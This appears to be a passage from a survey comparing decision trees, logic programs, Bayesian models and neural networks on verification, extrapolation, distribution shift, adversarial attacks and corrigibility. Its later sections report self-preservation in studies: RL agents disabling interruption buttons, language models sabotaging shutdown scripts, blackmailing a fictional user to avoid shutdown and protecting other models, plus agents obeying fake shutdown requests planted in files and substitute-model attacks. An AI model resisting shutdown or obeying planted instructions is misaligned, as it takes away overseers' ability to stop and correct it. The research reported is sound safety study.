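In larger models, applicants who reach the same odds by different routes can share the rest of the graph, which helps keep it small. This doesn't always work. A naive Bayes model is equivalent to a points system, and counting completions is hard for points systems but easy for decision graphs. A fast method that always produced a small graph would therefore make counting easy for points systems too. The graph also leaves out the probabilities, so the auditor has to compile a new one whenever the bank changes its cut-off.

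Logic programs range from the easiest models to verify to the hardest. The one-rule loan program is as easy as the loan tree. But suppose the bank also wants to know which companies are connected by ownership:

`linked(X,Y) :- owns(X,Y).`
`linked(X,Y) :- owns(X,Z), linked(Z,Y).`

Both rules are correct and easy to read. But if companies A and B own shares in each other, Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, can by default loop between them forever while looking for a link to C that doesn't exist. Another method lists every link it can derive from the rules and stops when it finds no new ones. With 1,000 companies there are at most a million links, so it always finishes. This works for Datalog, a restricted language whose rules can't create new objects.

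A logic program whose rules can create new objects, such as ever longer lists, can imitate any computer program. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no method can determine, for every such program, whether it will stop or whether it will ever approve an applicant with a score below 600. Even for Datalog, no general method can tell whether two programs give the same answers on every possible database, which a bank might want to know after rewriting its policy. Software can still prove that many ordinary logic programs stop. But in the worst case, logic programs are harder to check than relu networks, which always stop after their last layer and which a computer could check completely given enough time.

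### Stating what to prove

All these methods need an exact requirement, which many safety goals lack. For example, some of the sentence-classifier problems in VNN-COMP come from a European legal requirement that chatbots disclose that they aren't human when asked. The designers collected sentences in which people ask this and used software to produce variations of each one, including misspellings and paraphrases. A language model turned each variation into a list of numbers, which the designers reduced to 30. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the variations of a sentence. The classifier must recognise every point in that box as the same kind of question.

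Proving this exact requirement would not prove that the chatbot complies with the law. A new paraphrase might fall outside the box, and the box might include sentences with a different meaning. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers or the chatbot's reply, which could be untrue even if the classifier recognises the question. Even for this limited requirement, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 problems in this group, although the designers had trained the classifiers to resist such changes.

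Images raise the same problem. Nobody has a formula for "a picture of a car 10 metres ahead", so one VNN-COMP benchmark uses one neural network to generate the pictures and another to estimate the distance. Verification tools then prove that the second network's estimate stays close to the distance given to the first. If both networks misrepresent real cars in the same way, the proof will still succeed. Guaranteed Safe AI would allow learned world models at the weak end of its scale, and these carry a similar risk.

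Requirements about the inputs themselves are easier to write. "A higher balance never turns an approval into a refusal" can be stated without describing the world, and the aircraft rules refer only to measured quantities such as distance and speed. Such requirements are as easy to state for a network as for a tree. How hard a requirement is to write therefore depends more on the task than on the paradigm, though people also tend to use trees for tasks with clear numerical inputs.

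### Proofs written by AI

Writing proofs used to take so much skilled labour that few developers attempted it. In 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the company Axiom Math published one for the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Teams of AI agents wrote each proof in less than a month.

AI can also build the verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to create Vibecheck in two months, and it was the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and had no penalties. Nobody has proved that its code is correct, so the judges' tests are the main reason to trust it.

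Proofs that are easy to produce will probably help most with systems that people design to be provable, such as the software in ARIA's projects. Frontier models don't meet many of the requirements people would like to prove about them, because attackers can make these models produce harmful answers. Mathematical skill can't make those requirements provable, but a skilled AI might find the counterexamples sooner.

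Even when a network meets a requirement, proving that it does may be impractical. The proof has to rule out every counterexample, which may mean covering an enormous number of cases, and most computer scientists believe that for some networks no short proof exists. An AI could still find a short proof for a particular network if the network's structure allows one.

Fermat's Last Theorem also has an unusually clear statement: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians can compare that sentence with the formal version in a few minutes. A bank's lending policy or a rule against "harm" is much harder to compare with its formal version, and a proof checker doesn't make the comparison. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) trains a language model to judge, yes or no, whether a formal statement is faithful to its source text. The model could catch many mistakes,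 but its answers come without proof. If the bank's policy requires "a score over 600", an AI could prove that a program follows the rule `S > 600`, but someone at the bank would still have to say whether an applicant with exactly 600 should get the loan.

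## Behaviour on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

The robustness proofs in the last section cover small changes to known inputs. People also use models on inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the output depends on how each type of model extrapolates.

Suppose a bank has always lent people twice their monthly income, so that y = 2x, where x is the income and y is the loan, both in thousands of dollars. The bank's records contain incomes from 0 to 10. It fits four models to these records and uses each to predict the loan for a customer with an income of 20.

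| Model | Answer at x = 20 | How it gets there | Right if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Just under 20 | Its last leaf stores the average of the largest loans on record | The bank caps loans at $20,000 |
| Linear model | 40 | It continues the line | The rule holds for all incomes |
| ReLU network | About 40, or 39 if its last slope is 1.9 | It continues the slope it had at the edge of the data | The rule holds for all incomes |
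| Gaussian process with a constant mean | 10, with a 95% range from −2 to 22 | It returns to the average loan | Incomes this high are typing errors |

A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that predicts from nearby cases. This one starts from a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 6, and assumes that the correlation between two cases falls with distance. With a length scale of 2, the correlation across a gap of 10 is exp(−10² / (2 × 2²)), or about four in a million, so the records have almost no effect on its prediction at x = 20. The predicted range there is wide but still excludes 40.

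The records cannot show which of these answers is right, because they fit a bank with a cap and a bank without one equally well. A model's type determines how it extrapolates, but whether its answer is correct depends on whether the bank has a cap. "Type" here has to mean something narrower than the paradigm, since a tree with a linear formula in each leaf would answer 40, and so would a Gaussian process with a linear trend.

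Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the outputs of ReLU networks start to follow straight lines almost as soon as inputs leave the training range, and proved that the outputs of very wide two-layer networks must eventually do so. If the true rule is linear, such a two-layer network provably learns it everywhere, given enough data in every direction from zero. The network may still come close to 40, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it because the bank's records contain no negative incomes and so don't meet this condition.

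Other neural networks extrapolate differently. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three small networks on y = x² for x from −3 to 3. Outside that range, a ReLU network roughly follows the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the right answer is 36. The output of a network with sigmoid units, which have a maximum output, levelled off at 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The output of a network with GELU units, which are common in transformers, kept growing in straight lines and reached only about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000. The outputs of large networks with many inputs often drift towards a constant instead, much as the Gaussian process's do, but without the error bars.

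Rocha and colleagues argue that a model extrapolates correctly only if its calculation has the same structure as the process that produced the data, and that finding the right rule also makes it possible to tell which distant questions the data settle. In one test, the correct rule settled 56.3% of distant questions, but distance-based uncertainty measures rated those same questions as the most uncertain. The Gaussian process likewise overstates uncertainty if the bank's rule really is 2x, but a model that assumes 2x will be confidently wrong at a bank with a cap.

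### Cases outside a logic program's vocabulary

A logic program handles new individuals easily. The rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent applies to any family, including one that is new to the program. Rocha and colleagues contrast this with models that learn a separate list of numbers for each known person. Such a model has no basis for an answer about a new person because it has no numbers for them.

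Missing facts are harder. Suppose someone who has just moved to the country applies for a loan and has no credit score. The loan program's rule needs a fact of the form `score(X,S)` and finds none, so it cannot prove that the applicant qualifies. Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. The newcomer gets the same refusal as someone with a score of 400, and nothing in the output distinguishes the two. If the bank had instead written

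`approve(X) :- \+ defaulted(X).`

where `\+` means "cannot be proved", the program would approve the newcomer, who has no recorded defaults. The programmer's choice of wording decides what happens to people about whom the bank knows nothing.

A safer program has separate rules for approval and refusal, and passes an applicant to a loan officer when it can prove neither. This is an advantage over an ordinary decision tree, which puts every applicant in some leaf. But the program detects only the gaps its rules can express. If an applicant's wealth is in a family trust and no rule mentions trusts, the record looks complete and the program approves or refuses as usual.

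Language models process a new name as a series of word fragments, so they can apply a rule to people whose names were not in their training data. Rocha and colleagues doubt that the models really apply rules, citing older studies in which accuracy fell sharply when researchers swapped names or reversed the premises of a puzzle. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, since teams of language-model agents have written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. However, the agents had a proof checker to reject their mistakes, and a bank that asks a language model about an unusual applicant usually has no comparable check.

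### Trees and networks on shifted tables

Most real shifts are less extreme than doubling the largest income on record. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) collects 15 of them. Each task asks for a yes/no prediction from a table of real data, and the test group differs from the training group. The benchmark includes only tasks on which well-tuned standard models lose accuracy. The best boosted trees lost 34 percentage points when predicting whether pupils at unfamiliar schools would answer the next question correctly, 23 on home-equity loans to applicants in a different risk band, and only 2.6 on whether people in another region would vote.

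The study compared 19 methods, including boosted trees, ordinary networks, transformers for tables and techniques designed for robustness. None consistently beat boosted trees. The robustness techniques narrowed the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy, but mostly by lowering ordinary accuracy. Across all tasks and methods, the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.81. Ordinary accuracy and the change in how common the outcome was together explained 99% of the variation in shifted accuracy, which leaves very little to be explained by the type of model. Some of this fit, however, comes from pooling easy and hard tasks.

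A change in how common an outcome is can lower the accuracy of any type of model. Suppose a bank's model correctly refuses half of the applicants who would default and wrongly refuses 5% of those who would repay. When 10% of applicants would default, the model classifies 90.5% of applicants correctly (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.95). In a recession, when 40% would default, it classifies only 77% correctly, even though its error rate for each group is unchanged.

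TableShift included no single readable decision trees, logic programs or Bayesian networks. It also predates tabular foundation models, the strongest current rivals to boosted trees. These are transformers trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. A bank, for example, can give such a model its past loans and a new applicant as input, and the model makes a prediction without changing its weights. According to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), these models now often beat boosted trees on small and medium data sets.

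Tabular foundation models still perform worse under shift. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on three TableShift tasks in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*. The probability that a model ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case fell by 0.003 to 0.060. These drops can't be compared directly with Gardner's larger ones, because accuracy can fall merely because defaults become more common, whereas a ranking score doesn't. As in TableShift, models that scored better on ordinary data tended to score better on shifted data. Loza and colleagues didn't test boosted trees, so their study doesn't show which type loses less.

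Further training can make a large difference on unfamiliar data. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts TabPFN, the best-known tabular foundation model. When moved from one American state's data to another's, the unadapted model had a mean accuracy of 78.2%, but its "worst" accuracy, presumably for the group it served least well, was 64.2%. The better version of the paper's method raised the mean by only one point, to 79.2%, but raised the worst accuracy by 12.7 points, to 76.9%.

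### Same training, different models

When models have nearly equal accuracy on ordinary inputs, that accuracy is a poor guide to how well they will handle unfamiliar ones. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over 20 times as large. If the results follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would differ by about 11 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted which copies would do best on the pixelated ones.

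D'Amour and colleagues call such a training procedure underspecified, because the data and the accuracy test don't determine which of many models it will return. They found the same problem in BERT, an early transformer for text. They trained 100 versions that judged sentence similarity about equally well, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do.

Simple models can be underspecified too. A standard model of an epidemic has two main numbers, the daily transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D. If that rate is 0.2 a day, both β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.3 with D = 10 fit the data. The two versions match in the first weeks, but the share of people infected at the same time peaks at about 15% in the first and about 30% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the predicted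 peaks differed by orders of magnitude between some pairs of versions. They also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. All had similar accuracy for British patients, but their accuracy varied widely for other patients.

When several versions of a model fit the training data equally well, it is easier to choose between them if the model is readable. For example, doctors can rule out one version of an epidemic model by measuring how long patients stay infectious. No known measurement would determine the correct value of a particular weight in ResNet-50, so developers have to test each trained copy on data that differs from the training data.

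The interchangeable models form a Rashomon set, and Rudin hopes to find a simple model among them. D'Amour and colleagues show that having so many interchangeable models is also a risk, because a developer who looks only at accuracy picks one more or less at random. Their results are compatible with the correlation in TableShift, because that correlation covers models and tasks with large differences in accuracy.

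### When Bayesian averaging makes things worse

If many models fit the data, an obvious response is to use all of them, as a Bayesian neural network does. It is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights, unlike the Bayesian networks described earlier, which consist of probability tables. It starts from a prior distribution, updates it with the data, and averages the predictions of all the resulting weight settings. Many researchers expected this to help with unfamiliar inputs, because the predictions would differ there and the average would reflect that uncertainty.

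Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) report the opposite in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. On ordinary images, a Bayesian network was over five percentage points more accurate than the same network with standard training. But on the most heavily pixelated images, it was 44% accurate, while the standard network was 69% accurate.

Some inputs never vary in training. In a well-known set of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, which the computer stores as zero. A weight that multiplies zero has no effect on any prediction, so the training data don't constrain it. Standard training penalizes large weights, which pushes this one to zero, while the Bayesian method leaves it spread across its prior distribution. When noise brightens a corner pixel in a new image, the pixel has no effect on the standard network's prediction, but the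 Bayesian network multiplies it by random weights.

These random weights don't cancel out. Suppose a hidden unit receives only the corner pixel, and its weight is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If the pixel is 1, the unit outputs relu(1) = 1 half the time and relu(−1) = 0 the other half. The average is 0.5, whereas the unit outputs 0 in the standard network. Without the relu, the average of 1 and −1 would be 0, which is why Bayesian linear regression and Gaussian processes usually avoid the problem. The problem also arises when a combination of inputs never varies, such as percentages that always add up to 100.

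Izmailov and colleagues reduced the damage from corrupted inputs with a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data hardly vary, though this didn't help with every kind of corruption. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained standard networks also worked well. The full Bayesian calculation is so slow that they could test only small networks, and its poor results don't apply to faster approximations that stay close to standard training.

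Ignoring a new signal can also be a mistake. If no past customer had an account frozen by a court, a bank's standard network may not change its prediction when one does. A Bayesian network of tables also falls back on its prior when it has no data, but people can choose that prior deliberately. The loan officers' prior of ten imagined loans with one default gives a 10% estimate for any row without real loans, and an officer who thinks 10% is too low for frozen accounts can raise it.

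### Attacks that work on several types of model

An attacker looks for the unfamiliar input that does the most damage. An adversarial example is an input altered, often only slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested whether examples made to fool one type of model also fool others. They trained a deep network, a decision tree and three other types of model to recognise handwritten digits, altered test images to fool each one, and then tested every model on all the altered images.

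The decision tree was the easiest to fool. It misclassified between 47% and 89% of the images, depending on which model the attack targeted, while the deep network misclassified between 1% and 38%. Fooling the tree took changes only about a tenth as large as those in the other images, so the images made to fool it were a weaker test of the other models. Small changes can fool a tree because each of its tests has a sharp threshold. In the loan tree, an applicant with $59,999 needs only one more dollar to pass the first test.

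Attackers can fool a model without knowing its type. They send it inputs, record its outputs and train a substitute model on both. They then design inputs that fool the substitute and try them on the original model. With 800 queries and a simple substitute, Papernot and colleagues made a model hosted by Amazon misclassify 96% of their adversarial images and one hosted by Google misclassify 89%.

This early study used small models and simple images, but newer models for tabular data have similar weaknesses. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues attacked models that score credit applications in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025). The attacker could see the whole model but had to keep each application plausible, so a salary could not be negative, for example. Two tabular foundation models classified only 8.5% and 10.2% of the attacked applications correctly, compared with 52.6%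 for the most robust specialised neural network. Attacked applications made using the foundation models also caused random forests and boosted trees to make errors.

Training on attacked examples raised the specialised network's score to 81.5%. Replacing some of the past loans in a foundation model's input with attacked versions raised its score from 9.9% to 41.2% without changing its weights. Language models have a similar problem with jailbreaks, and resistance to them varied widely among the models in the 32-model study.

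### Capable agents with the wrong goal

A classifier that fails on an unfamiliar input gives a wrong answer, but an agent may competently pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define it as a failure in which the agent earns little reward in the new setting, but its behaviour looks more like pursuing another goal than acting aimlessly. They think this could be worse than incompetence because a capable agent can do more harm.

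When the coin was moved in the CoinRun experiment described earlier, the agent trained to collect it usually ran past it to the right-hand end of the level, but still avoided the enemies and obstacles on the way. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which moving the coin around within the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

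In another of Langosco's experiments, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were worthless.

The training objective affects how likely goal misgeneralization is. Standard RL maximises average reward. Suppose a coin worth a reward of 10 is at the right end of all but 1% of training levels. An agent that always runs to the right, and misses the coin in that 1%, still averages 9.9, so training puts little pressure on it to change. Training can instead minimise the agent's largest expected regret. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent gets on a level and the best it could have got. On the levels where the coin has moved, the same agent's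 regret is 10, the maximum possible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately maximising average reward can produce goal misgeneralization and that approximately minimising the largest regret cannot. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

An agent's earlier training also affects how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Most were then trained again, usually with a different object. The researchers gave each agent pairs of objects it had not seen together and recorded which one it went to. Its choices were fairly consistent. Object scores based on some of the agent's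 choices predicted which object it would prefer in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

In one study, agents generally favoured shape over colour. But in one of Langosco's mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both teams trained neural networks with the same RL algorithm, so the paradigm doesn't determine which feature an agent will pursue.

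Brown and Young could partly predict an agent's preferences from its training history, including for kinds of training their method had not covered. They hope this will eventually help with language models, which also go through several stages of training. Their agents were small networks in mazes of 64 squares. Even in these, preferences from the first round of training often survived the second, so developers who retrain an agent to correct its goal may leave part of the old goal in place.

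## Accepting interruption and correction

In everyday English, a corrigible person is someone whom others can correct. AI researchers mostly use a narrower meaning from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, who call a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares the two meanings. A system can be corrigible in one sense but not the other. For example, a bank may find a model very hard to change although nothing in it resists, or it may run an agent that anyone could redirect with one sentence but that acts to avoid being switched off.

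### Changing a model without breaking it

Logic programs can be the most predictable to change. If a program contains no negation, adding a rule can only add conclusions and retracting one can only remove them. A bank that adds a rule approving anyone with a guarantor therefore knows, before running the program, that no approved applicant will lose a loan. Negation removes this guarantee. Suppose the program contains

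`approve(X) :- \+ defaulted(X).`
`defaulted(X) :- missed_payments(X,N), N >= 3.`

The bank decides that the second rule is too harsh and retracts it. The program can then no longer prove that anyone has defaulted, so it approves everybody.

Pruning a decision tree replaces a test, and everything below it, with a single leaf, so only applicants who reach that test can get a different decision. If the bank prunes the score test from the loan tree and marks the new leaf "approve", the only change is that people with at least $60,000 and a low score get loans. But a tree may spread one policy over many branches. In the savings-and-loan example, a tree needed at least 19,999 leaves to match one network unit. To accept people whose savings fall up to $100 short, the bank would change one number in the network but would have to rebuild much of the tree.

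In a Bayesian network, the effect of revising a prior depends on how much data the bank has. The loan officers' prior counted as ten past loans with one default, and 40 real loans with nine defaults brought the estimate to 20%. If the officers raise their prior to five defaults in ten, the estimate becomes 28%. With 4,000 real loans and 900 defaults, the same revision moves the estimate only from 22.5% to 22.6%, so officers who think the records are misleading have to overwrite the table. Changes also spread along the arrows, so a new table for how debt affects credit score alters the predicted default rate of every applicant whose score is missing.

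An ordinary neural network offers no such list of who will be affected. Suppose a network approves totals of zero or more and gives a wrongly refused applicant a total of −0.3. Adding 0.3 to the output unit corrects that decision, but it also approves every other applicant with a total between −0.3 and 0. Retraining on the corrected case shifts many weights at once, so it can also change decisions that nobody meant to change. Similarly, DeepSeek's training on examples of reasoning left a Llama model more vulnerable to one type of attack. Retraining can also change too little. Brown and Young's maze agents often kept preferences from their first round of training. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) tries to shift a small model's answers in invented shutdown scenarios from "keep" to "stop" while preserving its answers on other tasks.

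With a language model, the bank can also rewrite the prompt without changing the weights. This is the easiest change to make, but the bank can't list in advance which answers it will alter. Reversing a change is equally simple for every type of model, since the bank only has to restore the old file.

### Q-learning, Sarsa and the red button

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) deals with agents that keep learning while people interrupt them. In its main example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay inside even though its designers gave it the right reward. For the same reason, a robot that could reach its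 off switch might learn to disable it.

One term in the learning rule determines whether this happens. Both rules below update Q(s, a), the estimate of future reward that DQN also learns, after the agent receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ is the discount factor.

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

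Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes there, even if an operator forced it.

Suppose a route gives no immediate reward and the discount is 0.9. It leads to a state where continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, and an operator makes the agent stop half the time. Q-learning values the route at 0.9 × 10 = 9. Sarsa values it at 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5. If another route has no interruptions and is worth 6, only the Sarsa agent switches to it. The Q-learning agent stays on the interrupted route, although it earns only 4.5 there on average.

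Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under standard conditions and that Sarsa doesn't. Sarsa gains the property with a small change: when an operator forces an action, the update instead uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy. They also prove a weaker version of the property for a slightly modified, idealised agent. This agent can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so great learning ability doesn't by itself rule out safe interruption.

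The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so the button cannot always work from the start. Under one permitted schedule, a press takes effect with probability 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited the state. If c is 1, a press fails one time in ten after 100 visits and one time in 100 after 10,000. A smaller c makes failures rarer but gives the agent fewer chances to explore. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every algorithm can easily be made safely interruptible, and named policy search, which adjusts the policy directly, as a doubtful case. Developers mostly use methods of this kind when they apply RL to language models.

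*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the prediction on two deep RL agents, each with a small neural network. The agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses one point per step. On the way it must enter a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing it for the rest of the episode, but it can turn the freezing off by taking a detour to step on a button. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, the direct route takes eight steps and scores 42 if the agent isn't frozen, while the detour takes 12 steps and scores 38. A frozen agent loses about 100 points, so the direct route averages about −29, and an agent that includes interruptions in its score has a strong incentive to press the button.

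A2C, which learns from its own actions as Sarsa does, learned to press the button that disabled interruptions. Rainbow, an extension of DQN that uses the Q-learning rule, ignored the interruptions, but Leike and colleagues first had to change its code to record the action that the interruption imposed instead of the one the network had proposed. A developer who recorded the wrong action could lose this indifference to interruption, even though the algorithm would still be called Rainbow.

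Another of their tests reversed the ranking. A flask of whisky gives the agent 5 points but then makes most of its moves random, so it takes far longer to reach a gold coin worth 50. Rainbow drank the whisky because its Q-learning rule values each state as if the agent will act perfectly from then on. With the Sarsa rule instead, it learned to walk around the flask. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) classes Q-learning's tolerance of interruption as a form of ignorance. The agent disregards anything that might later stop it from acting well, whether an operator's interruption or the effect of the whisky.

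### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

A more capable agent may understand that people can switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which such an agent would not disable the switch. In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a person, U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

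Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that U, the value of its action to the person, is 10 and a 20% chance that it is −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the person knows U and decides rationally, they allow the action only when U is positive, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the robot gains 4 by keeping its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

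The incentive weakens if the person makes mistakes. If they choose wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e in this example, so the robot defers only while e is below one third. A robot certain that U is 10 would lose by deferring to anyone who ever wrongly presses the switch. Sometimes people don't want a robot to defer. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot may also defer less as it becomes surer of what people want, including when it is wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that developers should not build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

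This could be an argument for Bayesian methods, which represent uncertainty explicitly. But *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that the uncertainty has to be about the right thing. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider theory behind the off-switch game, an agent learns what a person values from what the person does. In Carey's example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the agent believes the action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then expects the action to be worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1. Nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice, so it ignores an order to shut down even though it is still uncertain about θ.

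In 5% of cases, the agent has the faulty formula and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. The average loss of 2.5 is more than the person can gain in the other cases. If programmers instead hard-code the agent to obey the shutdown order, the person can tell it to take the safe alternative and shut it down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average.

Hard-coding obedience to a shutdown order still fails if the agent can avoid the place where it would receive the order. Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't reliably help. If the reward is large, even a correctly programmed agent shuts down when it should be working. If the reward exactly matches what the agent expects from carrying on, even a trivial gain from avoiding the button is enough to make the agent avoid it. The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still holds, but it assumes that the agent reasons from a correct model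 of what people might want, and people need an off switch most when such assumptions fail. Carey would rather depend on one small, verified shutdown module than on an entire prior being correct.

Even with a correct model, the conditions for accepting shutdown are demanding. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent accepts shutdown if four conditions hold, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed.

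### Shutdown experiments on language models

In September 2025, Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that several language models had sabotaged their own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the fullest version of the experiment, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and were told partway that requesting the next one would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88–95% of runs.

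Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when it was told to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted the task, and 2% when it was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that most models were more likely to resist when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to take priority over the user's instructions.

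Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When it told three models that shutdown did, and exactly how to comply, they stopped resisting, even when they learned that newer models would replace them. They also complied when the shutdown came after the maths was finished. The wording seems to matter a great deal, since Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well than DeepMind's when the DeepMind team tried them in its version of the test.

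These results are good evidence against a strong drive to survive in this experiment. They are weaker evidence against the older theoretical worry that almost any unfinished task gives an agent a reason to stay on, even without such a drive. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A clear order of priorities removes the conflict between finishing a task and accepting shutdown if developers think of it in advance. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether they can do so for every harmful shortcut, not only for shutdown.

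Thorstad also objects that the maths test involved no serious harm, that it was a single task, and that most of the resistance that survived clear instructions came from one model. Other experiments are harder to explain by a conflict between orders. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe their tests from the previous year, in which models from several companies blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. Most did so even without an assigned goal. In April 2026, Fortune reported on a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human patterns or avoiding harm to other agents, but could not tell which. *The Law of Stop* points out that such scenarios are stylised and that models often suspect a test, so the experiments show what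 models can do but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of programming work. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, a total of 63,000 tests. Agents could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from the authorised operator. The agents failed to stop 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench, both sets of benchmark tasks, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

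The table gives Terminal-Bench results. The last column comes from a separate test without signatures, in which the team hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Fake requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
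| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, an agent that readily obeys its operator may also obey an impostor. Fable 5 ignored nearly all fake stop requests but also kept working after 23% of the genuine ones. With a signature check, it stopped after every genuine request. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) describes a similar tension between a model's ability to object to bad instructions and people's ability to correct it. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be reasonable caution about who is giving the order, and developers can reduce it by changing the system around the model.

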